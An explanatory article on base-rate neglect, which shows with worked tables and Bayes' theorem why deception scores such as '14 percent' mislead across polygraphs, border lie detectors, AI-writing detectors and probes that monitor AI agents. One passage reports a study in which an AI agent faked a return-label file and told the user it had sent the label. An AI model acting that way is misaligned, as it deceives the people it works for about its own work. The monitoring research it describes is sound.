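# Base-rate neglect and confidence scores: why a 14 percent deception probability can mislead

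## What are a deception score, a base rate and a false positive?

A deception score is a number that a computer program assigns to a person's statement, a recorded interview or an AI model's output to measure how closely it resembles examples of lying. Many programs print the score as a percentage, so a border guard, a personnel officer or an engineer who supervises an AI system may see "deception probability: 14 percent" beside a name and have to interpret it. The obvious reading, that there is a 14 percent chance (about one in seven) that this person or system is deceiving, may be roughly right or badly wrong, depending mostly on how common deception is where the program is used. It also depends on the examples developers used to build the program and on whether anyone has compared its scores with the truth.

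Such figures are older than today's AI systems. *Recent Developments in Polygraph Technology* (Olsen, Ansley and colleagues, 1991) described a computerised polygraph that might report deception "with a probability of 0.89", and singled out the probability figure as new. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a reporter's test of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial in which travellers answered an on-screen avatar's questions while a webcam recorded their faces. At the border, a guard's tablet displayed a score out of 100. The reporter had answered every question honestly, but the system rated four of her 16 answers false and gave her a 48. The Hungarian officer who assessed the result said it called for further checks, though nobody carried them out.

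Governments are still interested in using AI to judge trustworthiness. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate it from text, voices and faces. The agency that vets holders of US security clearances has since said that its polygraph modernisation does not involve large language models, vocal analysis or reading facial expressions. It did not address other models, which researchers had been developing to look for "deceptive speech" patterns in language.

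### From a statement to a number

The programs behind these scores are classifiers, which use measurements to sort cases into categories, here deceptive and honest. In a polygraph test, for example, an instrument records breathing, cardiovascular activity and the electrical properties of the skin while the examinee answers questions. Software then reduces each recording to a few numbers called features, such as the size of the skin response after a question. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, describes how developers at Johns Hopkins University built PolyScore, a program that turns features into a percentage. They took the records of 323 criminal suspects whom they presumed deceptive and 301 whom they presumed truthful, and looked for the feature weights that best separated the two groups. In one version, a larger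 skin response raised the weighted total, with a weight of +5.5, and a larger value on a breathing measure lowered it, with a weight of −2.6.

The weighted sum, call it *s*, can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 becomes 50 percent, and a sum of about −1.8 becomes 14 percent. The percentage is therefore just the weighted sum on another scale, and any peculiarities in the 624 examinations used to set the weights also affect the percentage.

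A competing program, the Computerized Polygraph System (CPS), calculated its percentage differently. It estimated how typical an examinee's result was of known deceivers and of known truth-tellers, then combined the two estimates using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule needs a starting probability. The National Research Council notes that the developers set it at one half, which amounts to assuming that half of examinees are lying. A different starting probability would have produced a different percentage from the same breathing and sweat measurements. Readers of the result see none of this, and those who take the figure for the chance of a lie are following the profession's own usage, since the American Polygraph Association's *Terminology Reference* (2022) describes scoring algorithms as estimating the likelihood of deception.

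A deception detector can work from written statements alone, without sensors. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues collected 1,536 short texts about weekend plans, half of them true and half invented, and trained an open language model from Google to tell them apart. They trained and tested the model five times, each time using four fifths of the texts for training and the remaining fifth for testing, so that every text was tested once. A developer can also ask a language model for a score without this training. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an argument and reply with a deception score and an explanation. The model generates such a score as text, and the score need not be based on a count of past cases.

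Developers can also check an AI model for deception by recording the activity inside its network as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these internal activations. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, applied probes to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it created a file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user that it had sent the label. The researchers replayed such runs through a second, open model. A probe scored each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the agent had written, and the run received the highest of those scores. Using the highest score is a sensible way to find one lie in a long record, but that score is not automatically the probability that the run contains a lie.

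### From a number to a flag

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the program flags a case as deceptive. Some systems use two cut-offs and leave the cases between them undecided. Because systems set their cut-offs differently, a 14 percent probability of deception can lead to different results. PolyScore labelled an examinee deceptive above 95 percent and truthful below 5 percent, so 14 percent would have counted as inconclusive. The version of CPS that its developers published in 1988 declared an examinee truthful once the probability of truthfulness passed 70 percent. A 14 percent probability of deception is an 86 percent probability of truthfulness, so the examinee would have passed.

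The National Research Council calls such thresholds policy choices by researchers and programme managers, and remarks that this is not always appreciated. It found little awareness of the idea among the agencies that run polygraph programmes, and perhaps some resistance to it, since an adjustable cut-off makes the test sound less scientific. The choice can matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had 37 runs in which an agent had made a false claim. With the threshold at a level where 1 percent of innocuous turns set off the probe, it caught 18.9 percent of those runs, which is 7 of them. When they allowed 2 percent it caught 21, and at 5 percent it caught all 37. The probe was the same throughout. (They counted false alarms per turn and catches per run. Since runs averaged 16 turns, an honest run gives the probe many chances to go off, and the share of honest runs with at least one false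 alarm could be well above 5 percent.)

### The four outcomes

Once a threshold is set, each case has one of four outcomes. The program can flag a lie (a true positive, or hit) or let it pass (a false negative, or miss). It can also flag an honest statement (a false positive, or false alarm), as happened to The Intercept's reporter, or let it pass (a true negative).

Counting these outcomes requires knowing who lied and deciding what counts as a lie. In the first 2,000 polygraph screenings at the US Department of Energy, 85 employees showed a "significant response", and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor security infractions. Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, the 85 were false positives unless some were hiding something worse. Polygraph examiners seemed to count such admissions as proof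 that the test had worked, which would make the same 85 people true positives, and the charts can't show which definition to use.

A hypothetical example avoids this difficulty because the lies are known in advance. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest statements, and a laboratory tests it on 1,000 statements, 500 of which are lies.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
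|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 400 true positives | 25 false positives | 425 |
| No flag | 100 false negatives | 475 true negatives | 575 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of a detector are fractions of the numbers in this table. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Meaning | Other names | In this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that really are deceptive | Prevalence | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
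| Hit rate | Share of deceptive cases that the detector flags | Sensitivity, recall | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of honest cases that the detector flags | One minus specificity | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that fall on deceptive cases | Positive predictive value | 400 / 425 = 94% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all cases that the detector gets right | | 875 / 1,000 = 87.5% |

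The hit rate is the share of liars the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of truthful people it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are lying. A guard or a supervisor always starts with a flag and wants to know whether that person is lying, so they need the precision, 94 percent, rather than the 80 percent hit rate or the 5 percent false alarm rate.

Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to inflate, though it sounds the most like a measure of how well the tool works. Zhang and colleagues tested nine AI models on tasks that put them under some pressure to mislead. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an automated judge reached a decision on 466 runs and found deception in 10. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about the other 456, an overall accuracy of 98 percent, but would have missed all 10 deceptive runs.

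The same experiment shows that the base rate depends on the cases being examined, not on the detector. On one set of tasks, the share of runs that the judge called deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A monitor moved from one model to the other would face a different base rate, even if the monitor itself stayed the same.

The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more likely that result is in a deceptive case than in an honest one. For a flag from the example detector, it is 80 percent divided by 5 percent, or 16. Because the laboratory used equal numbers of lies and honest statements, there are also 16 correct flags for every wrong one (400 correct and 25 wrong). Counts like these are called natural frequencies, and they are often easier to follow than percentages of percentages.

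### What the laboratory result rests on

The example detector is better than many real ones because it has a low false alarm rate; its hit rate is ordinary. The text classifier that von Schenk and colleagues built caught 81 percent of lies, but it also flagged 47 percent of truthful statements. In a sample of 510 statements, half of them lies, those rates give 206 correct flags and 120 false ones, a precision of 63 percent. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical test of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, that flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty. That test catches 80 percent of the deceivers, with a false alarm rate of 16 percent and a precision of 83 percent. The hit rate and base rate are almost the same in all three cases, so precision falls from 94 percent to 63 because of the false alarm rate. A developer who advertises only the share of lies caught leaves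 that rate out.

All three examples have a base rate of one half, which is common in research on lying. In the mock-crime experiments that Olsen and colleagues describe, researchers pick half of the volunteers at random, ask them to commit a pretend crime, and then give everyone a polygraph test. In *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, each participant described an event from their own life twice, once truthfully and once with lies worked in, and a language model told the two kinds of text apart with 64 percent accuracy. This design is useful because the experimenters know who lied, having given the instructions, and a classifier can learn from as many lies as truths. von Schenk and colleagues add that if people could choose whether to lie, the lies in the sample would come only from those willing to tell them.

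An even split between lies and truths also makes it easy to confuse two different rates. In the example, 5 percent of honest statements receive a flag, and 6 percent of flags (25 of 425) are on honest statements. These rates are close only because the example has equal numbers of lies and truths.

A program's scores are calibrated if they match how often deception occurs, so that, for example, about 14 in 100 of the cases scored at 14 percent turn out to be deceptive. Only comparing scores with outcomes can establish this. When Zhang and colleagues call a threshold "calibrated", they mean that it is set to produce a chosen false alarm rate. Base-rate neglect is the error of judging a case from the evidence about it while giving too little weight to how common deception is among such cases.

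Test accuracy, threshold and base rate together determine how many false positives come with each true one. When the National Research Council varied them in turn, the base rate made by far the largest difference. An experimenter can arrange for half the people in a laboratory study to lie, but outside the laboratory the proportion may be very different. Suppose the example detector is used in an office where 1 statement in 100 is a lie, and it still catches 80 percent of the lies and flags 5 percent of the honest statements. Only about 14 percent of its flags will be right.

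## Why can most flagged statements be honest?

Most flags in that office fall on honest statements because nearly all the statements there are honest. Suppose the detector reads 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies and 9,900 are honest, a base rate of 1 in 100. It flags 80 percent of the lies, or 80 statements, and 5 percent of the honest statements, or 495.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
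|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged statements, or 13.9 percent, are lies. In the laboratory, where half the statements were lies, 94 percent of the same detector's flags were right. The detector still flags 80 percent of lies and only 5 percent of honest statements, but there are so many more honest statements here that they make up most of the flags.

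The same thing happens with medical tests. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, worked through the same numbers for a rapid dementia screening test. The test looks for mild cognitive impairment, which affects just over 1 percent of the population and may develop into dementia. It detects about 80 percent of people with the condition and clears about 95 percent of people without it. If 10,000 people take the test, 575 test positive, but 495 of those don't have the condition, so Colquhoun calls the test "clearly useless".

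A flag is useful for deciding which statements to read first, because it raises the chance of a lie from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. A reviewer who rereads only flagged statements will find about one lie in every seven, whereas one who picks statements at random will find about one in every hundred. But most flagged statements are still honest, so a flag is poor evidence against the person who made the statement.

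A pass deserves some caution too. Of the 9,425 statements that the detector passes, 20 are lies, about 1 in 470. A pass raises the probability that a statement is honest only slightly, from 99 percent for all statements in this office to 99.8 percent.

### Bayes' theorem from the counts

The calculation works for any detector and any number of statements. Call the base rate *p*, the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* statements, *N × p* are lies, and the detector flags *N × p × h* of them. The other *N × (1 − p)* statements are honest, and it flags *N × (1 − p) × f* of those. Dividing the flagged lies by all the flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

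precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

For the office, this is 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05), which is 0.008 / 0.0575, or 13.9 percent.

This is Bayes' theorem, named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, after his death. Textbooks usually write it with a vertical bar that means "given", so that P(lie | flag) is the probability that a statement is a lie, given that the detector has flagged it:

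P(lie | flag) = P(flag | lie) × P(lie) / P(flag)

The table shows why the theorem holds. Lies are 1 percent of all statements, and the detector flags 80 percent of them. Flagged statements are 5.75 percent of all statements, and 13.9 percent of them are lies. Multiplying either pair of percentages gives the same 80 flagged lies in 10,000 statements, so the two products are equal, and dividing both by P(flag) gives the theorem.

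A second version uses odds, and it is easier to do in one's head. Odds compare the number of cases on each side, so a base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99 that a statement is a lie. The theorem says to multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 16 for the example detector's flag:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 16 = 16/99

Odds of 16 to 99 mean that 16 of every 115 flagged statements are lies, which is again 13.9 percent. The same calculation applies to statements the detector passes. It passes 20 percent of lies and 95 percent of honest statements, a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, so a pass lowers the odds of a lie, initially 1 to 99, to about 1 to 470.

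The odds version separates information about the detector from information about the office. A developer can measure the detector's ratio of 16 in a laboratory, but laboratory tests of the detector can't reveal the office's 1 to 99 odds of deception.

### The same detector at other base rates

If the hit rate and false alarm rate stay fixed, the detector's precision depends only on how common deception is where someone uses it. The counts below are for 10,000 statements in each place.

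| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 95.0% |

As the base rate falls below 10 percent, the number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all statements are already honest and the detector flags one in 20 of them. Correct flags fall in proportion to the base rate, from 800 to 80 to 8. Half the flags are right at a base rate of 1 in 17, or 5.9 percent, where the 16 honest statements for every lie exactly offset the likelihood ratio of 16. When lies are rarer than that, most flagged statements are honest.

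An office can raise the base rate by choosing which statements the detector examines. If it sends only expense claims that conflict with a receipt, perhaps 10 percent of those are false, and 64 percent of flags are then correct. Colquhoun gives a medical example in which about 5 percent of people over 60 have mild cognitive impairment, compared with 1 percent of everyone. Among the over-60s, 46 percent of the same test's positive results would be correct (400 out of 875).

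The table holds the two rates fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate, but the rates may change outside the laboratory. People who lie for money may be harder to catch than volunteers who make up a story about their weekend, and honest people may be more nervous at a border than in a laboratory. Results in an office could therefore be worse than the table shows (or, less plausibly, better).

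Most real detectors are also less accurate. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, applied Bayes' theorem to iBorderCtrl, the EU border trial. Its developers had tested the lie detector on recordings of 32 people playing truthful or deceptive travellers, and reported that it correctly classified 73.66 percent of the deceptive cases and 75.55 percent of the truthful ones. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If 5 percent of travellers lie, 13.7 percent of those flagged are lying. If 1 in 1,000 lies, the figure is 0.3 percent. So a precision of about 14 percent can come from a fairly good detector where lies are rare, or from a much weaker one where they are five times as common.

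iBorderCtrl's reported accuracy was not unusually low. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) puts the average accuracy of deception detection at only about 20 percentage points above guessing, whether people or programs do the scoring, and judges this unsatisfactory for large-scale use where few people are of interest. If a detector is right 70 percent of the time about both lies and honest statements, then in the office it flags 70 lies and 2,970 honest statements. About 2.3 percent of its flags are right.

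### Why cutting false alarms helps more

A developer could raise the 14 percent by catching more lies or by flagging fewer honest statements. Catching every lie, with the false alarm rate still at 5 percent, would give 100 correct flags and 495 false ones, a precision of 17 percent. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5 percent, with the hit rate still at 80 percent, would raise precision to 24 percent. Cutting it to 1 percent would give 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of 45 percent.

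Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the hit rate, for two reasons. First, the office has only 100 lies to catch, so each percentage point added to the hit rate produces one more correct flag, while each point taken off the false alarm rate removes 99 false flags. In a laboratory with equal numbers of lies and honest statements, a point on either rate changes the same number of flags. Second, the hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. Raising it from 80 to 100 percent multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.25, while the false alarm rate can in principle fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. For most flags in this office to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.8 percent, or about 1 percent if the detector caught every lie.

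Computer security has had this problem for decades. Some intrusion detection programs monitor a network for unusual activity, and almost all the activity they monitor is harmless. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that such programs need a low false alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited his argument and found that the field still didn't clearly understand how low the false alarm rate must be. It recommends that researchers study false positives as closely as true positives.

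Lowering the false alarm rate usually means raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more lies. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the example detector's false alarm rate to 0.5 percent but halves its hit rate to 40 percent. The detector then makes 40 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Precision rises from 14 to 45 percent, with about 445 fewer false flags, but the detector misses 60 lies instead of 20. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how harmful a false flag is compared with a missed lie.

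### Doing better than no detector at all

Overall accuracy hides all of this. The detector gets 9,485 of the 10,000 statements right, about 95 percent, and its accuracy rises as lies become rarer, even though its flags become less reliable. This happens because the detector is right more often about honest statements, passing 95 percent of them, and they make up more of the total as lies become rarer. As with DeepSeek's runs, a detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate, with 9,900 right.

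Long before automated lie detectors, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied this comparison to the tests that clinicians used for diagnosis and prognosis. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, they considered a test efficient only if it allowed more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. For the great majority of tests, it was difficult or impossible to tell whether they met this standard. One reason, Meehl and Rosen complained, was that base rates were "virtually never reported".

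Whether a detector meets their standard depends on its precision. Compared with never flagging, each correct flag removes one error and each false flag adds one, so a detector does better than never flagging only if more than half its flags are right. In the office, the example detector removes 80 errors and adds 495. It would need a base rate above 5.9 percent to do better.

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides, gives real figures for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The F scale can help psychologists spot people who exaggerate their symptoms. Where the base rate was 45 percent, a cut-off of 90 classified 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for assuming that nobody was a case. Where the base rate was 16 percent, the same cut-off classified about 74 percent correctly, compared with about 84 percent for assuming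 that nobody was a case. Raising the cut-off to 100 increased the scale's accuracy to 84 percent, matching that assumption, and exactly half the people it flagged were cases.

Meehl and Rosen's comparison treats a missed lie and a false flag as equally bad, which an office may have good reason to reject. A bank, for example, might gladly investigate ten honest customers to find one fraudster. But Meehl and Rosen's complaint about missing base rates holds however the errors are weighed, and it still applied to lie detectors more than 60 years later. Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, point out that many papers compare automated detectors using signal detection theory, which measures how well a detector separates two groups. Its basic quantities, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, don't depend on how large the groups are.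 Using theoretical arguments and an example based on real data, Twitchell and Fuller showed that leaving out the base rate makes detectors look more accurate and more useful than they are, especially where few people intend to deceive. They recommend that researchers consider both the base rate and the harm that errors cause.

### Swapping the two probabilities

People who read that a detector catches 80 percent of lies often conclude that a flagged statement is 80 percent likely to be a lie. They are confusing the probability that a lie is flagged with the probability that a flagged statement is a lie, an error known as the confusion of the inverse. The hit rate is the 80 detected lies divided by all 100 lies, while the precision is the same 80 divided by all 575 flagged statements, or about 14 percent.

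The hit rate and the precision are equal only when there are as many flags as lies. In the laboratory there were 500 lies and 425 flags, so someone who mistook the 80 percent hit rate for the 94 percent precision would have guessed only 14 points too low. In the office there are almost six flags for every lie, and the same mistake gives an answer nearly six times too high. People who work with evenly split test data can therefore learn a shortcut that fails badly in practice.

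Meehl and Rosen noticed their own colleagues making this swap. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested for it in a setting closer to theirs than the hypothetical puzzles that psychologists had mostly used. Participants were trying to be accurate, and they estimated the base rates themselves, so an unfamiliar statistic supplied by the experimenter can't explain their errors. They still tended to give the two inverse probabilities the same value, even when they had judged one of the two underlying things to be more common, so their answers contradicted each other.

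A courtroom version of this mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the culprit left blood of a type that 10 percent of people share, and the defendant has that type. A prosecutor might argue that the defendant is 90 percent likely to be guilty. But in a town of 1,000 people, about 100 have that blood type and only one of them is the culprit, so without other evidence the defendant's chance of being guilty is about 1 percent. The prosecutor has confused the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. A manager in the office makes the same mistake by reasoning that because the detector flags only 5 percent of honest statements, a flagged statement has only a 5 percent chance of being honest. In fact, 495 of the 575 flagged statements are honest, or 86 percent.

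The prosecutor's fallacy and base-rate neglect often occur together, and people sometimes use the names interchangeably, but a person can commit one without the other. An analyst in the office might understand both error rates and correctly calculate the likelihood ratio of 16, but forget that lies are rare. She would then put the odds of a lie at 16 to 1, or 94 percent. She has not swapped any probabilities, but her answer is 80 points too high because she ignored the base rate. Her method would be right in the laboratory, where lies and honest statements are equally common. The manager's reasoning would still be fallacious there, although his 5 percent would happen to be close to the true 5.9 percent.

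*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found base-rate neglect, to varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5 percent chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before a scan. The scan detects 85 percent of fractures but also wrongly reports a fracture in 25 percent of patients who don't have one. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is only about 15 percent. A surgeon who says 40 percent has probably considered how rare the fracture is but given it too little weight.

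### Can a second test solve the problem?

Testing flagged statements again can make the flags more reliable. If a second flag is as informative as the first, it multiplies the odds by 16 again. Odds of 16 to 99 become 256 to 99, and the chance of a lie rises from 14 percent to 72 percent. The second test flags 64 of the 80 remaining lies and about 25 of the 495 honest statements, so about 64 of the 89 statements flagged twice are lies. But requiring two flags means the office misses 36 lies instead of 20.

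This works only if the office requires both tests to flag a statement. If it runs both tests on everyone and acts on either flag, it catches 96 of the 100 lies but also flags about 965 honest statements, and precision falls to 9 percent. The same thing can happen by accident when an investigator keeps retesting someone until a result looks suspicious.

The 72 percent figure also requires the two tests to be independent. Among honest statements, and separately among lies, a flag on the first test must not make a flag on the second more likely. Running the same program again on the same text does not meet this condition. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, it flags all 575 statements again, and the chance that a flagged statement is a lie stays at 13.9 percent.

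Using a different program on the same recording may not help much either. If an honest employee's voice shook because she was frightened of losing her job, a second voice analysis will detect the same shaking. Two text classifiers may both flag an honest writer's vague wording, particularly if their developers trained them on similar examples. Suppose the second program still flags 80 percent of the lies that reach it, but also flags half of the honest statements that fooled the first. It then flags 64 lies and about 248 honest statements, so the chance that a flagged statement is a lie is 21 percent, far short of 72 percent. The result depends on the second program's false alarm rate among honest statements that the first has already flagged, which developers don't measure when they test each program separately on fresh statements.

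Vrieze's slides give the example of a clinic where a quarter of patients have a disorder. One positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to 74 percent, and a positive result on a second, independent test raises it to 98 percent. But Vrieze warns that evidence which is both valid and independent is rare. Combining related tests requires knowing how strongly their results are correlated, and that can differ between people who have the disorder and people who don't.

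A British murder trial showed the harm a false assumption of independence can do. Sally Clark's two baby sons died in separate incidents, and in 1999 a jury convicted her of killing them. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, had told the court that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was about 1 in 73 million. He treated the deaths as unrelated and multiplied the chance of one by itself. If some families have a genetic or other predisposition to cot death, however, a second death is much more likely after a first. The figure also needed to be compared with the chance of a double murder, which is tiny as well. Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, later estimated that two natural deaths were between 4.5 and 9 times more likely than two murders. A higher court overturned the conviction in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had withheld evidence that could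 have helped Clark.

A second check is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the detector's. If an employee says that she spent Tuesday at a client's office, the client's visitor log does not depend on how her voice sounded when she said so. The log will sometimes be wrong, perhaps because a receptionist forgot to sign her in, but that is no more likely for a nervous speaker than for a calm one. If such logs contradicted 80 percent of lies and 5 percent of honest statements, a statement that failed both checks would have about a 72 percent chance of being a lie.

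## What can a figure of 14 percent refer to?

The office detector's 13.9 percent describes 575 flagged statements as a group. A "14 percent" beside one employee's name on a screen could be that figure, but developers also show several other kinds of number as percentages, and the display often doesn't make clear which kind it is.

| What the number is | What 14 percent then means |
|---|---|
| A calibrated chance | Of all cases with this score, about 14 in 100 are deceptive |
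| A raw model output | This case ranks above cases scored 13 and below cases scored 15 |
| The precision of the tool's flags | Of all the cases the tool flags, about 14 in 100 are deceptive |
| A share of the text or recording | The tool flagged 14 percent of the sentences, or of the minutes |
| A language model's stated guess | Asked how likely deception was, the model wrote "14 percent" |
| Confidence in a verdict | The tool rates its verdict, "honest" or "deceptive", as weakly supported |

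A guard or a supervisor wants to know how likely deception is, and only the calibrated chance is a direct measure of that. Some of the other figures can be converted into a chance with extra information, but readers can't tell what information they need unless they know which figure is on the screen.

### Chances, rankings and guesses

Even a calibrated probability depends on what the tool measured. If the tool analysed only an employee's wording, its score would stay at 14 percent even after a visitor log contradicted her and raised the chance of a lie well above that.

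A detector's raw score can rank statements well without being a probability. Suppose a developer squares every score, so that 0.14 becomes about 0.02, or takes square roots, so that it becomes about 0.37. The statements stay in the same order, and if the developer adjusts the threshold to match, the detector flags the same ones, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate. Measuring those two rates therefore can't show whether 2, 14 or 37 percent is the right figure.

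*WOLF* (2025) treats ranking and calibration as separate properties for this reason. AI agents play Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly lie to the rest, and each agent scores its suspicion of the others. The researchers measure ranking by how well these scores separate deceptive statements from honest ones, and calibration by whether a suspicion of 0.6 goes with deception about 60 percent of the time.

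Those suspicion values are language models' stated guesses, as were the deception scores that GPT-4o wrote in *Caught in the Act*. If the prompt doesn't mention how common lying is, nobody can tell what base rate, if any, the model used, so nobody knows how to adjust the guess to the rate of lying in a particular office either.

### A share of the text

Turnitin, a company whose software checks students' work, reports an AI-writing percentage that is easily mistaken for a probability. Its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels the sentence as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. The reported figure is the percentage of the evaluated sentences that received the label. (The model skips lists, headings, references and code, so this may not be a percentage of the whole essay.)

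An essay with 28 of its 200 sentences labelled would therefore score 14 percent. The chance that it contains AI writing is 100 percent if the labels are right, and zero if the student wrote all 28 sentences herself. The 14 percent doesn't help a teacher tell which is the case.

Turnitin no longer shows teachers a score of 14 percent. According to *Using the AI Writing Report*, its current guide for instructors, results from 1 to 19 percent appear only as an asterisk with a percent sign, without a number or highlighted sentences, because false positives are more common in this range. Turnitin (2023) found this by running 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT's release through the detector. At first the company added the asterisk but kept the number, because teachers disliked the idea of hidden scores. Numbers in this range now appear only in reports generated before July 8, 2024. The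 asterisk marks a result as unreliable, and the company's tests don't support reading it as "probably innocent."

UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a guide for instructors, says that a higher score means AI is more likely to have generated or altered the work. This is partly true, since false positives are more common at low percentages, but it encourages instructors to read 80 percent as an 80 percent chance that AI was used. Even a correct percentage measures AI writing rather than deception because, as Turnitin points out, some teachers allow or assign AI tools.

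A score of 14 percent from a rival detector, Originality.ai, is even harder to interpret because the company's website describes the score inconsistently. *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* (2026), a help page from the company, describes the score as a confidence signal and warns that 90 percent does not necessarily mean AI wrote 90 percent of a document. *Is That Text AI or Not*, a guide on the company's website, describes the score as the percentage of the text that is likely AI, but a table further down the page describes it as confidence.

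### The record of all flags

Precision is an average over every flag, and some flags are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose 75 of the office's 575 flagged statements scored far above the threshold and 45 of these are lies, while the other 500 scored just above it and include 35 lies. The overall precision is still 80 out of 575, or 14 percent. But a statement in the high-scoring group has a 60 percent chance of being a lie, and one in the low-scoring group has a 7 percent chance. A manager who can see a statement's score should use the figure for that score, and should use 14 percent only when all they know is that the detector flagged the statement.

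Published test results contain other percentages that readers may confuse with precision. Turnitin's 2023 update used "false positive rate" for two measures. Its rate for documents, under 1 percent, is the share of human-written documents that the detector flags, which is a false alarm rate. Its rate for sentences, about 4 percent, is the share of highlighted sentences that a human wrote, which is one minus the precision.

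The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* concludes from the 1 percent false positive rate that 1 in every 100 claims of AI use is likely to be false. That would follow from a precision of 99 percent, which the company did not report. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 50 of them largely written by AI, and the detector flags 40 of the 50. It also flags about 1 percent of the other 950, or nine or ten essays, so about one claim in five is false.

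Researchers who test lie detectors on AI models often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses it because it does not depend on the proportion of lies in the test set, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. The chance that a flagged answer is a lie does depend on how common lies are, so balanced accuracy can't be that chance. One of the paper's detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 81 percent. If 1 answer in 100 is a lie, a detector that catches 81 percent of lies and passes 81 percent of honest answers would be right in only about 4 percent of its flags.

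### Verdicts, confidence and red bars

Readers can't interpret a confidence figure without knowing which verdict it belongs to. In an experiment published in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), Charles Honts, Krista Forrest and Adela Stepanescu showed 83 polygraph examiners videos of confessions by imprisoned juveniles. The examiners judged each confession true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A rating of 6 could mean a firm belief that the confession was true or a firm belief that it was false, so the researchers put all the ratings on one scale by multiplying those for "false" verdicts by −1.

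A program's confidence also has to be converted into a chance of deception. "Honest, 86 percent confident" is equivalent to a 14 percent chance of deception, if the 86 percent is calibrated. "Deceptive, 14 percent confident" is odder, because a program that estimated a 14 percent chance of deception would usually return the verdict "honest". The developer may have set a low threshold, so that the program flags many cases that are probably honest, as the office detector does. Or the developer may have used a scale on which 0 means a 50 percent chance that the verdict is right and 100 means certainty. On that scale, "deceptive, 14 percent" means a 57 percent chance of deception, and "honest, 14 percent" means a 43 percent chance.

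Pangram, which makes a detector of AI-written text, says that most detectors sold to large organisations show a "confidence" in their detection percentage. A report could then read "14 percent AI, high confidence", meaning that the tool gives a high confidence rating to its estimate that 14 percent of the text is AI-written.

A scale can also run the other way. EyeDetect, a test that tracks a person's eyes while they answer true-or-false questions, produces a credibility score from 1 (least credible) to 99 (most credible), according to *Automated Deception Detection for Adult and Juvenile Offenders* (2017), by its manufacturer, Converus. A 14 on this test therefore points towards deception, though a reader could mistake it for a low deception score.

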